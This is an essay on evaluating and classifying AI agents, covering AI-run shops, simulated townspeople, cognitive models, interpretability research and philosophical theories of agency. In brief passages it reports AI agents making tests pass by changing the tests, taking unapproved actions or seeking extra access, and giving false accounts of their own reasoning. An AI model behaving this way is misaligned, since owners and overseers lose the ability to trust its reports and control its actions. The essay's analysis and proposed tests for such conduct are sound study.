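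An agent can also work without human help and still produce work that an expert won't accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work reviewed the two results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

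Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers may judge harshly when someone else answers their question. But these researchers knew the problems well and could judge more than whether the code ran. If Kirgis and colleagues had scored only the engineering, the agents would have looked fully capable of research.

### An AI that runs a shop

The best-documented long trial outside a laboratory is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a safety startup, signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access. Andon Labs told Luna to open a shop and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired staff. It has run the shop since April 2026.

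The shop's financial results are poor. After five months, just over $60,000 of the budget remained, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken about $20,000, and the AI model alone had cost about the same. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* reports that Luna had calculated the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. Its takings averaged roughly $130 a day. High prices may be one reason. Luna asked $48 for a book that normally sells for $25.

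Published figures for the loss differ. Huxiu puts it at $62,000 after four months, while etailment's figures imply that a little under $40,000 of the budget was gone after five. The larger figure might include the bill for the AI, which would make up most of the difference, but neither account makes this clear. The losses are also weak evidence about Luna's abilities without a comparison. With rent at $7,500 a month, a person opening a gift shop there might well have lost money in the first five months too.

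The record of who made the decisions is more informative. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, which is the kind of weakness in lasting memory that a cognitive profile should reveal. It recommended dismissal only after Andon's staff eventually told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. World Journal's *AI當老闆也會炒人 全美首店開業4個月卻虧4萬元* adds that the engineers had to investigate repeatedly before they established grounds for the dismissal.

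Headlines about an AI firing a worker therefore overstate Luna's independence. On Feng and colleagues' scale, Andon was an approver in the final step. But Andon's staff also noticed the problem, started the inquiry and pointed Luna to the evidence, which goes well beyond approving. Luna seems to have had far more freedom over stock and prices. A single level for the whole shop would hide this difference, so anyone classifying the agent should assign a level to each kind of decision.

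Andon had also limited what Luna could do to people. The company is the legal employer and guarantees the workers' pay. According to etailment, Andon stepped in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labour law. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) describes software that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff when Luna breaks a rule. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) says the premise of Andon's earlier vending-machine trial was an agent running a business with no human input, which clearly doesn't describe the shop.

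Shop workers also make corrections that may never be recorded in an intervention log. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a clerk's account from *IEEE Spectrum*. The store's AI, Luna, kept mistaking an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it. He sometimes ignored its instructions to check the back room because he didn't want to leave the sales floor unattended. He said, "It's almost like I'm running the store," but also called Luna a decent manager.

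An agent called Mona runs Andon's café in Stockholm and has had similar trouble. ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע* reports that Mona several times missed the bakery's deadline for ordering bread, so the staff bought pastries at a supermarket. In its first months the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000. Andon then replaced Mona's underlying model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Mona cut back its orders. Even so, in November 2026 the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the cost of running the AI often matched or exceeded the day's revenue.

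Each business is a single run, so it is hard to separate ability from luck, location and the help of good employees. Replaying particular decisions partly solves this. Andon tested seven leading models on the dismissal case. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a larger project, in which a model called Beam runs a vending business in its developer's New York office. Andon will turn selected moments into test cases it can repeat many times with Beam and other models. Spending caps and human approval for bank transfers operate outside the model, so an observer can state exactly what Beam is permitted to do, regardless of what it is capable of.

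### What to record

A classifier should write down the task type, the success rate, the interventions, the permissions and who checked the result. For the coding agent, an imaginary record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Task type | Faults in the shop's invoicing program, each worth 1 to 4 hours of a programmer's time |
| Success rate | 17 of 20 repairs correct: 11 without help and 6 with it |
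| Interventions | Two passwords supplied, one pricing rule explained, three wrong approaches stopped |
| Permissions | May read every file and run tests; the owner must approve publication; no access to payments |
| Who checked | A programmer not involved in the repairs, who compared new invoices with hand calculations |

The agent completed 85% of the repairs, but only 55% without help. A seller could truthfully advertise the 85% figure, but an owner who wants the agent to work while they sleep needs to know the 55% figure. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 20 repairs. If these were a random sample of similar faults, a 95% confidence interval for the overall success rate would run from about 62% to 97%.

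Evaluators should describe the interventions as well as count them. Anyone can quickly supply a password, but only someone who understands the program can stop the agent when it takes a wrong approach. If the owner can't do that, the three repairs that depended on it should count as failures for this shop.

The record also needs a date, because the model can change during a trial. Stan reported in August that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but News Anyway says it was running on Claude Fable 5 in July. If both are right, the shop's accounts combine the work of at least two systems. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, which developers would have to renew when the model changes.

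## Telling an ability from an imitation of it

An agent can finish a job and still leave its owner with a false idea of what it can do. Suppose the shop owner asks the coding agent to write to the customers whom the invoicing program overcharged, and the letter opens by saying how well the shop understands their frustration. Someone who says that the agent "mimics" a human ability here could be making any of three claims:

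- appearance: the letter reads as though a person wrote it;
- performance: the letter keeps as many customers as a competent employee's letter would;
- process: what happened inside the system resembles what happens in a person who understands why a customer is annoyed.

Each claim can be true without the others. An actor playing a surgeon can look convincing without being able to operate. A pocket calculator matches people at arithmetic, but nobody would mistake it for a person or expect it to work through a sum as a schoolchild does. The shop owner mainly needs the claim about performance to be true, while a psychologist who studies the machine to learn about people needs the claim about process.

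### Twenty-five simulated townspeople

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) tried only to make characters behave believably. They built a simulated town called Smallville, in the style of the computer game The Sims, and filled it with 25 characters run by gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then used in ChatGPT. Each character started with a paragraph about its job and relationships. The researchers compared the characters to animated Disney figures and stated that believable behaviour did not imply genuine agency.

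A character's history soon became too long for the model to take in at once. The harness therefore stored each observation as a sentence and, at every step, supplied the memories with the highest scores:

score = recency + importance + relevance

The harness multiplies recency by 0.995 for each game hour since it last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance from 1 to 10 when the harness stores the memory. For example, it gave cleaning a room a 2 and asking a crush on a date an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The harness rescales each score to between 0 and 1, then adds the three. If someone asks a character about a party, yesterday's invitation might score 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9 = 2.3 and this morning's breakfast 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2, so the harness gives the model the invitation.

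The harness also uses these memories for reflection and planning. In reflection, the model draws general conclusions from what has happened whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, and the harness stores these conclusions as new memories. Without reflection, a student called Klaus chose to spend an hour with Wolfgang, a neighbour he often passed but hardly knew, but with it he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. In planning, the model sketches the day in five to eight parts and then divides these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would have lunch three times, at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

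Park and colleagues then tested versions of the system with some of these parts removed. They asked 100 people to watch a replay of a character's life and rank five answers to questions such as what the character would do if its breakfast were burning. Four answers came from versions of the system, and the fifth came from a person hired online who had watched the same replay and answered in character. The researchers turned the rankings into scores using a method similar to chess ratings.

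| Who or what answered | Believability rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 |
| No reflection | 26.88 |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | 22.95 |
| No memory, reflection or planning | 21.21 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one between the bottom two. This is good evidence that memory, planning and reflection each made the answers more believable, at least with a 2023 model.

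The ratings are not evidence of how an answer was produced. The crowdworkers' answers came from human minds but ranked fourth out of five, so the evaluators were not rewarding the presence of human thinking. Park and colleagues meant the crowdworkers as a basic standard, not as the best a person could do.

Believable behaviour is also different from good performance. Twelve characters heard about a Valentine's Day party, and five came. Of the other seven, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. People often behave like this, but it would be a serious fault in an agent whose job was to keep appointments.

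### Predicting what people choose

A stricter test of resemblance is to predict the choices that real people make. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 participants made over 10 million choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion weights, to predict each participant's next choice.

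In the *Nature* version of *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Centaur consistently beat established models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of experiment. It also predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data. It kept working when the experimenters changed a task's story or structure, and even in some entirely new domains.

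These results support a strong version of the claim about appearance. They don't show that Centaur performs tasks well, because a model that predicts people accurately must also reproduce their mistakes.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects to treating a model's match with human behaviour as a sign that it shares the mechanisms of human cognition. One of Binz and colleagues' own studies shows why this is a problem. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, whose reliability ranged from 60% to 90%. A second AI model, DeepSeek-R1, generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. As a formal model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5.

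The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted and the rule didn't. In a typical case, product A had two positive ratings and product B had three, but the most reliable expert favoured only A, and the participant chose A. So they replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model scored 71.7. This short formula fitted the choices as well as Centaur, a network with 70 billion weights. The two models work in almost entirely different ways, so their equally good fit doesn't show which of them, if either, works as the participants' minds did.

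Besides testing Centaur's predictions, Binz and colleagues compared its internal activity with brain scans. In one analysis, five people read 1,000 short sentences, and Centaur's internal activity predicted their brain activity slightly better than the original Llama's did. The correlation improved by 0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.0002 to 0.013, and the improvement wasn't significant in any single layer of the network. The analysis was mainly meant to check that the extra training hadn't destroyed the match Llama already had. It does that well, but it is very weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Binz and colleagues leave turning Centaur into a unified theory of cognition to future research. For now, its clearest use is in the product study, where psychologists used it to find what their own theory had missed.

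### Altered tasks and telling mistakes

The easiest way to check an apparent ability is to change the task. Some changes shouldn't affect the answer. If the coding agent can repair the discount fault, it should still be able to repair it after the judge renames the variables, switches dollars to euros and moves the calculation to another file.

Other changes should affect the answer, and these expose more imitations. The original program wrongly taxed the full price of a discounted order. Suppose the $10 off a $100 order now comes from a manufacturer's coupon, and local law charges the 20% tax on the full price in such cases. The correct total is then $120 − $10 = $110. The program is now right, but an agent that has only memorised the familiar repair will still change it.

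An agent that passes both kinds of test has shown an ability that extends beyond familiar cases, which is what Chollet had in mind when he distinguished intelligence from skill. Passing does not show whether the agent uses a human process. People also make mistakes on altered problems, so the judge should give some people the same versions to help interpret an agent's failure.

Mistakes give better clues to how an agent works. A Smallville character called Yuriko described her neighbour, Adam Smith, as the economist who "authored Wealth of Nations". A person with a poor memory might confuse two neighbours, but would be unlikely to credit one with an eighteenth-century book. The error suggests that the description came from the model's training text. Other characters walked into an occupied one-person dormitory bathroom, apparently because most dormitory bathrooms hold several people. Park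 and colleagues suggest that labelling it a "one-person bathroom" would probably fix this. The label would make the characters more believable without giving them the ability to notice that a room is occupied.

Mistakes that match people's are evidence that a system uses a similar process to theirs, but the evidence is much weaker if the system was trained on records of human mistakes. Centaur was trained on such records, so it can reproduce a mistake without whatever causes it in people. A judge should therefore look for shared mistakes on tasks for which the system had no such records.

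An agent's explanation of how it reached an answer may be wrong, so a judge who wants to know about the process has to examine the agent's internal workings. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, mention earlier research at Anthropic in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. People also invent explanations for their own choices, so a false explanation doesn't prove that the agent's process is unlike ours.

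### Looking inside a language model

According to global workspace theory, an influential account of consciousness, the brain contains many specialised processors that work in parallel without our noticing. At any moment, a little of their information enters a shared workspace, where all of them can use it. We can talk about this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude models.

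A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change to this list at one layer affects the words that the model produces then or later, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. The averages form a matrix J for each layer, which they used to turn the list of numbers h into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary:

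scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model uses in its last step to convert numbers into words. The "norm" operation rescales the list, and softmax makes the scores add up to 1. The highest-scoring words are the ones the model is disposed to say at some point, even if it is about to say something else. This method is called the Jacobian lens, and the J-space is the part of the model's activity that it picks out.

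They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" component with the one for "ant" and left everything else alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swapping that step's component changed the answer to the one that fit the replacement 70% of the time.

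In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model. When they asked it to name a famous author in the language of the passage, it gave Victor Hugo rather than Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it went on writing fluent Spanish. People show a similar division between deliberate reasoning and automatic skill. In the strongest version of a further test, suppressing the J-space brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but hardly affected tasks such as judging whether a text is positive or negative.

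This is much better evidence about process than Centaur's predictions, because Gurnee and colleagues changed one part of the process and the answers changed as they expected. It still has clear limits:

- The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, and some of its readings make no sense to the researchers.
- Swaps often fail. In a test of whether one concept could feed many different questions, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 at double strength.
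- The main experiments are Anthropic's studies of its own models. However, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights, in one of the commentaries collected in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues).
- The method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most customers of an AI company don't have.

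The resemblance to the brain is also partial. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory, call the discovery a landmark. But they point out that the brain keeps a thought active through loops between regions, whereas Claude's layers pass information in one direction and its only loop runs through the words it has already produced. About 25 words are active in the J-space at once, perhaps representing six distinct ideas, while human working memory holds three or four items. Claude also has no body, and conversations don't change its long-term connections.

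Not all neuroscientists accept global workspace theory, and a model could fit the theory well but still differ from people wherever the theory is wrong about them. It is fair to conclude only that Claude's process resembles one respected account of human thinking in some important respects. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has subjective experience.

### The Chinese room

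Some philosophers think no test of behaviour could establish understanding. In 1980, John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. He looks up the symbols in the rulebook by shape alone to find which symbols to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

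Searle's Chinese room argument concerns only process, specifically whether a certain process amounts to understanding. Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are perfect, so he grants both appearance and performance. Anyone who cites the argument to show that an agent will fail at a job has misread it.

The main replies come from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects on other mental states and the behaviour it leads to. They say that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese.

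Some functionalists respond that Searle's brain would now be running two minds. If someone told him a story in Chinese about a man who ordered a hamburger, he could answer questions about it in Chinese but not in English, as we would expect if separate minds knew the two languages. Searle found this absurd, but his feeling that he doesn't understand Chinese is evidence only about the English-speaking mind.

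Others suggested putting the program in a robot, so that its symbols would have some connection with real hamburgers. Searle replied that if he ran the program himself, the robot's camera would only send him more symbols.

The disagreement is about whether understanding requires anything beyond the right organisation. Searle thought that brains have causal powers that a program can't supply. Dehaene and Naccache take the functionalist side on the related question of consciousness. They think that becoming conscious of something is just a matter of it entering the workspace, and that people who demand a further ingredient are often dualists without realising it. The discovery of the J-space doesn't settle the matter, because Searle could follow a rulebook that included a workspace and still not understand Chinese.

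### The lookup table

Ned Block's 1981 argument is easier to connect with evidence. He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Their machine finds a stored conversation that matches what the judge has typed so far and prints the next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought all the intelligence would belong to the programmers and the machine itself would be about as intelligent as a toaster.

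Block's target was behaviourism, the view that being intelligent is just a matter of behaving intelligently. Functionalists can accept his example because they care about what happens between question and answer, and almost nothing happens there in the machine. In terms of the three claims, Block shows that perfect appearance and performance don't logically guarantee any particular process.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge could type any of 1,000 sensible things at each of 30 turns, the programmers would need to prepare for 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that he needed the machine to be possible only in principle. That is enough for his philosophical point, but real systems are limited in size, so one that copes with an enormous variety of new questions must be working out many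 of its answers.

Small lookup tables are possible, though. A model that has memorised the answers to a published test is one, and altering the tasks is a good way to expose it. The spider experiment provides a different kind of evidence, because a table would store the whole question next to the answer "8", with no separate "spider" to replace. When replacing one hidden concept changes the answer to the right one for an ant, the system is evidently doing more than looking up the question.

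So research on a model's internal activity can answer Block's worry for particular tasks, but Searle's would remain whatever we discovered about how a program is organised. The shop owner needs to know whether the repairs still work on altered invoices, and need not wait for either worry to be resolved. Anyone classifying the agent should write that it "understands tax" only if they cite evidence about how it reaches its answers. Otherwise, they should write that it passed the altered tests.

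## Whether "agent" is the right word without full human cognition

The coding agent counts as an agent for practical purposes, but some philosophers would still object to the word. Their objection has the same form whatever they think the system is missing, so we can write it with X standing for the missing feature:

1. Agency requires X.
2. Systems such as the coding agent lack X.
3. People who hear the word "agent" expect X.
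4. Therefore, calling these systems agents misleads people.

Premises 1 and 2 imply only that the systems aren't agents in one philosophical sense. That alone doesn't make the word misleading, because "agent" has several senses and people usually know which one applies. For example, readers don't take "oxidising agent" to mean that bleach has plans. The conclusion also needs premise 3, a claim about listeners that no theory of agency can establish. Theories of agency are relevant to the first two premises, and the result depends on what X is.

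### Beliefs and desires

On the standard philosophical view, an agent is a being that can act intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this view to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. According to a theory that developed from Davidson's work, an agent acts intentionally only if its beliefs and desires make the action reasonable from its own point of view and cause the action in the right way. For example, a shop owner acts intentionally if she opens the till because she wants change and believes there is some inside.

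Davidson showed why the right kind of cause matters with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and intends to loosen his grip, but the intention unnerves him so much that his hands loosen by themselves. Although his mental state caused exactly the movement he intended, he didn't perform an action, and someone watching from below couldn't have told that he hadn't let go deliberately.

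Davidson thought that only people have the beliefs and desires that agency requires. In 1982 he argued that having them requires language, which excludes thermostats and even a dog that brings its lead to the door. No machine could hold much of a conversation at the time, but a coding agent now can, so his requirement no longer clearly excludes it. However, even if belief requires language, it doesn't follow that anything that produces fluent text has beliefs.

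Daniel Dennett set a much easier standard. We take what he calls the intentional stance when we treat a system as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will act sensibly given them. The description is appropriate if it helps us predict the system's behaviour. A person playing a chess program does better by assuming that it wants to capture the queen than by tracing its code. Similarly, someone who knows that the coding agent has seen a failing test for discounts can predict that it will look for the discount code, without knowing any of its weights. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* uses this standard for the simplest kind of goal. It excludes pocket calculators, because saying that a calculator wants to get its sums right doesn't help anyone predict what it will do.

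Realists reply that an agent must contain states that represent the world and produce its behaviour. They argue that attributing desires to something can help predict what it does even when it has none. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched a film of moving shapes described them as if they had desires. A viewer might even have guessed a shape's next move this way, although the only desires involved were the filmmakers'. Language models learn from text written by people with goals, so a realist may suspect that a model's apparent desires are only traces of the writers' desires.

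Experiments on a model's internal activity help with part of this dispute. In Anthropic's spider experiment, an internal representation of the animal evidently caused the model's answer. But that experiment concerned a fact, and realists need evidence of desires too. The 2023 survey *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* describes research suggesting that language models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs and desires of whoever wrote the text they are continuing. But representing a desire isn't the same as having it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone.

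If X is beliefs and desires, premise 2 is false on Dennett's view and unproven on the realist view. Premise 1 is also open to doubt. Some philosophers think that people can act without any prior intention. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the example of jumping up to dance when hearing music. Others point to driving and jazz improvisation, in which skilled people respond directly to the situation. Defenders of the standard theory answer that even these actions usually serve some longer plan, such as the driver's plan to reach a destination.

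### Reflection on one's own desires

Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents because they care about which of their desires move them. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Frankfurt called the second desire a second-order desire because it is about another desire. The coding agent can write about its priorities when asked, but that is poor evidence that it has second-order desires.

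Requiring reflection for agency would exclude too much. A baby reaching for a rattle and a cat stalking a bird are both doing something, though neither seems to have a view about its own desires. Frankfurt used reflection to explain how persons differ from other agents, so he assumed that some agents lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* mentions his later complaint that the standard theory ignores how an agent guides an action while carrying it out. He thought that even a spider guides its legs when it walks, but not when someone moves them with strings.

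David Velleman thought reflection revealed a deeper fault in the standard theory. A person can, on reflection, disown any of the motives that cause an action, so an account that mentions only those motives may leave the person out and miss what he called "human action par excellence". Alfred Mele replied that someone who acts on a motive she disowns still takes part in the action, though in a defective way, and that a theory of action doesn't have to be a theory of the best actions. Mele seems right, and his reply also applies to machines. The coding agent's lack of reflection is a good reason not to call it a person, but calling it an agent doesn't imply that it is a person.

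Michael Bratman connects the fullest kind of human agency with memory and planning. People adopt lasting policies about which of their desires to treat as reasons, and these policies help make someone the same agent over time. A system that starts every job with no memory of earlier ones can't have such policies. Stored notes may not be enough either, given that the AI shop manager Luna lost track of its own attendance policy. These systems therefore lack something Bratman describes, but he presents his account as one of "full-blown agency", not as a minimum for being an agent.

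### Self-maintenance and norms of its own

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, start from living things rather than minds. They complain that most definitions rely on words such as "action" and "goal", which need just as much explanation as "agent". They propose three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient:

- Individuality: the system separates itself from its surroundings, so nobody else has to decide where it ends.
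- Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of changes in how it and its surroundings affect each other.
- Normativity: the system regulates these changes according to norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail by its own standard.

The asymmetry condition is difficult to make precise, because a system and its surroundings always affect each other. Barandiaran and his co-authors express it with three equations:

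dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the change in each state depends on both. A person who dives off a cliff and a person who slips off it fall according to the same laws. The third equation describes the difference between the dive and the slip. For a short time T, the diver's own muscles changed one of the conditions, p, by taking her off the ground. An agent makes changes like this repeatedly, while its surroundings typically don't.

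The table shows how the conditions apply to several cases. The last row is the verdict of Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*.

| Case | Individual? | Active source? | Own norms? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No, the tremors serve no norm | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No, the mother is | Yes, it needs to stay warm | No |
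| Bacterium swimming toward sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model | No | Partly | No | No |

The bacterium qualifies because its chemistry keeps rebuilding the membrane and the other parts that the chemistry depends on. Sugar is good for it, whatever an observer thinks, because this process stops without food. A language model has nothing comparable. People build it, power it and decide when to run it, and its developers chose the measure of error that shaped its weights. Its work neither changes those weights nor keeps it in existence. A bacterium starves if it keeps swimming the wrong way, but the coding agent's model stays the same whether a repair succeeds or fails.

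Barandiaran and Almendros accept that a language model partly meets the asymmetry condition when a harness feeds its output back to it, because the model then helps shape what it responds to next. They also claim that language models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them, and take this as a sign that the models have no norms of their own. Coding agents now routinely rerun tests and correct their own work, so that claim is out of date. But a system can detect a failure without having anything to lose by it, so their main argument still stands.

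The definition doesn't require life, so a machine might meet it. Suppose the coding agent had to earn the cost of its own computing from repairs, and the harness shut it down if it earned too little. The repairs would then pay for the computing that made them possible, a little like a metabolism. However, the operator would have imposed this rule and could drop it, so the norm would still come from outside the agent.

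van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, set a threshold that software could reach more easily. A system is an agent if its accessible history, its adaptive repertoire of behaviour and its environment always influence its actions and goals. They concluded that the best language models of the time weren't agents yet. They suggested combining the memory and planning system of the Smallville characters with modules like Coscientist, which used a language model to plan and run chemistry experiments. Many current agents have both tools and stored memories, so their verdict on language models in 2024 may not apply to them.

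Something that fails the 2009 definition might still count as an agent in ordinary usage. Barandiaran and colleagues think their conditions fit most everyday and legal uses of the word, but they offer the definition as a scientific proposal that may need revision. In ordinary questions about agency, people often just want to know who or what did something. After a crash, they may ask whether the driver or the software braked too late, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the software maintains itself.

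Philosophers call this kind "minimal agency". Despite its name, a system without it could still have more advanced kinds under the standard theory, which doesn't require intentional action to depend on self-maintenance. The argument does give a good reason to avoid saying that the coding agent cares whether the invoices are right.

### Whose goals they are

A more familiar objection is that an AI system has no goals of its own. The shop owner wanted correct invoices, the developers wanted a product that follows instructions, and the system carried out their wishes. Adewumi and colleagues point out that "autonomy" comes from a Greek word for making one's own laws. In their scheme, only a system that develops its own objectives reaches the highest level.

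Human employees are a counterexample. An accountant may file a stranger's tax return only because her manager told her to, but she is still the one who files it. A critic can answer that she took the job for her own reasons, such as her wages, and that she can resign. Barandiaran and colleagues make a related point that even when a social norm comes from other people, the individual makes it their own, and success or failure then has some effect on them. The accountant may be proud of her work or lose her job over it, whereas the coding agent earns no wages and has no life outside its work. This is a real difference, but it shows only that the accountant has other goals, not that the goal of filing the return had to start with her.

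Trained animals are a closer comparison. A police dog searches luggage for drugs without knowing about drug laws. Its trainer chose the goal and connected it with something the dog already wanted, perhaps a game with a ball. Developers similarly reward a model for successful repairs during training, but unlike the dog, the model had no desires before its training began.

How much this matters depends on whether a goal must have the right kind of origin to count. Evolution gave people hunger and fear, and their upbringing gave them many other aims that they didn't choose. If an outside origin disqualified a goal, very few human goals would count. Dung therefore wants an account of agency to be neutral about whether goals come from natural selection or a company's training process. He counts a system as more autonomous if it can learn new goals that its designer didn't deliberately give it,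 much as a cat learns new goals over its lifetime.

Subgoals make it harder to claim that all the goals belong to people. The shop owner asked for a repair, and the agent set out to find every file containing the word "discount". She may not know that such files exist. A critic can call this subgoal borrowed, because it serves her goal. That answer is less convincing when the agent makes the tests pass by changing the tests. Neither the owner nor the developers wanted that, so it is hard to say whose goal it was.

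In 2026, AI agents repeatedly took actions that nobody responsible for them had approved. These actions are good evidence that designers' and users' intentions don't determine everything a system does, but they don't show that the systems had formed lasting aims of their own. An agent may do something forbidden because it pursues an assigned goal too literally, misunderstands its permissions, or was rewarded for the wrong behaviour in training. Adewumi and colleagues go further, citing research in which leading models appeared to change the goals people had given them.

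Testers could investigate such cases with a method from animal research called outcome devaluation. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unappealing. If the animal stops pressing, it was pressing to get the food. If it continues, the pressing was probably a habit. A tester could tell the coding agent halfway through a job that the owner no longer needs the repair. If the agent stopped, any extra access it had obtained was probably a means to the repair. If it kept seeking access, the tester would have to consider other explanations, including a habit from training and a separate goal.

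So the objection fails if "goals of its own" means goals that come from nobody else, because people would fail that test too. If it means that the outcome has to matter to the system, the objection is much stronger, but it depends on the same disputed claims about self-maintenance or inner experience.

### Accounts that accept the word

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued in 2004 that an agent needs no mental states. It must be able to interact with its environment, change its own state without an outside trigger, and change the rules by which it does so. An observer judges these properties at a stated "level of abstraction", which specifies the features of the system that count. Floridi has since described systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence".

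Barandiaran and Almendros object that this approach is too liberal because it loses the distinction between an action and an event. Reaching for a bicycle is an action, while being blown toward it by the wind is only an event, and a machine's output may be more like the event. Floridi and Sanders do exclude simple machines, so not every output counts. But whether a program qualifies as an agent can depend on the level of abstraction. It may seem to change its own rules until someone reads the code and finds a fixed rule governing the changes. On their account, a claim of agency therefore has to state what the observer could see.

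Dung replaces the yes-or-no question with a profile on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, and intentionality, which is the ability to act for reasons. One system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. For example, a cat starts its own activities and acts directly on the physical world, while the coding agent may plan over more steps, in which case neither has more agency overall.

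Dung requires only minimal goal-directedness for agency, so even bacteria and chess programs count as agents. The label therefore conveys little, though he can reply that the useful information is in a system's profile. A deeper problem is that he assumes artificial systems could be agents, because an account that ruled them out couldn't describe how they differ. That is a good reason to want such a concept, but it won't persuade someone who thinks agency requires a living body.

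Companies offer a precedent for agency without a human mind. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that a group is an agent if it has states that work as beliefs and goals and can act on them. A group's view can even differ from the view most of its members hold.

| Director | Enough orders? | Enough cash? | Lease the van? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
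| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company votes on each of the two reasons and follows the result, it will lease the van even though two of its three directors oppose the lease. In a sense, the company then makes a decision that most of its directors don't make.

The best objection to using this precedent for AI is that a company's agency may come from the people in it, who have beliefs and desires, while the coding agent has no people in it. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, also denies that theories based on intention can establish autonomous agency in groups or in combinations of people and machines. She thinks only the approach behind the 2009 definition can. If she is right, the shop owner and her software might together be an agent even though the software alone isn't.

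In law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, within the authority the principal has given. Lawyers act for clients, and company directors owe duties to shareholders. Such an agent doesn't need goals of its own, and putting its own goals ahead of the principal's would usually breach a duty of loyalty. The complaint that the coding agent only pursues its owner's goals therefore describes what a good legal agent should do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think agency law is a valuable framework for AI, particularly its rules on the scope of authority, disclosure of information and delegation to subagents.

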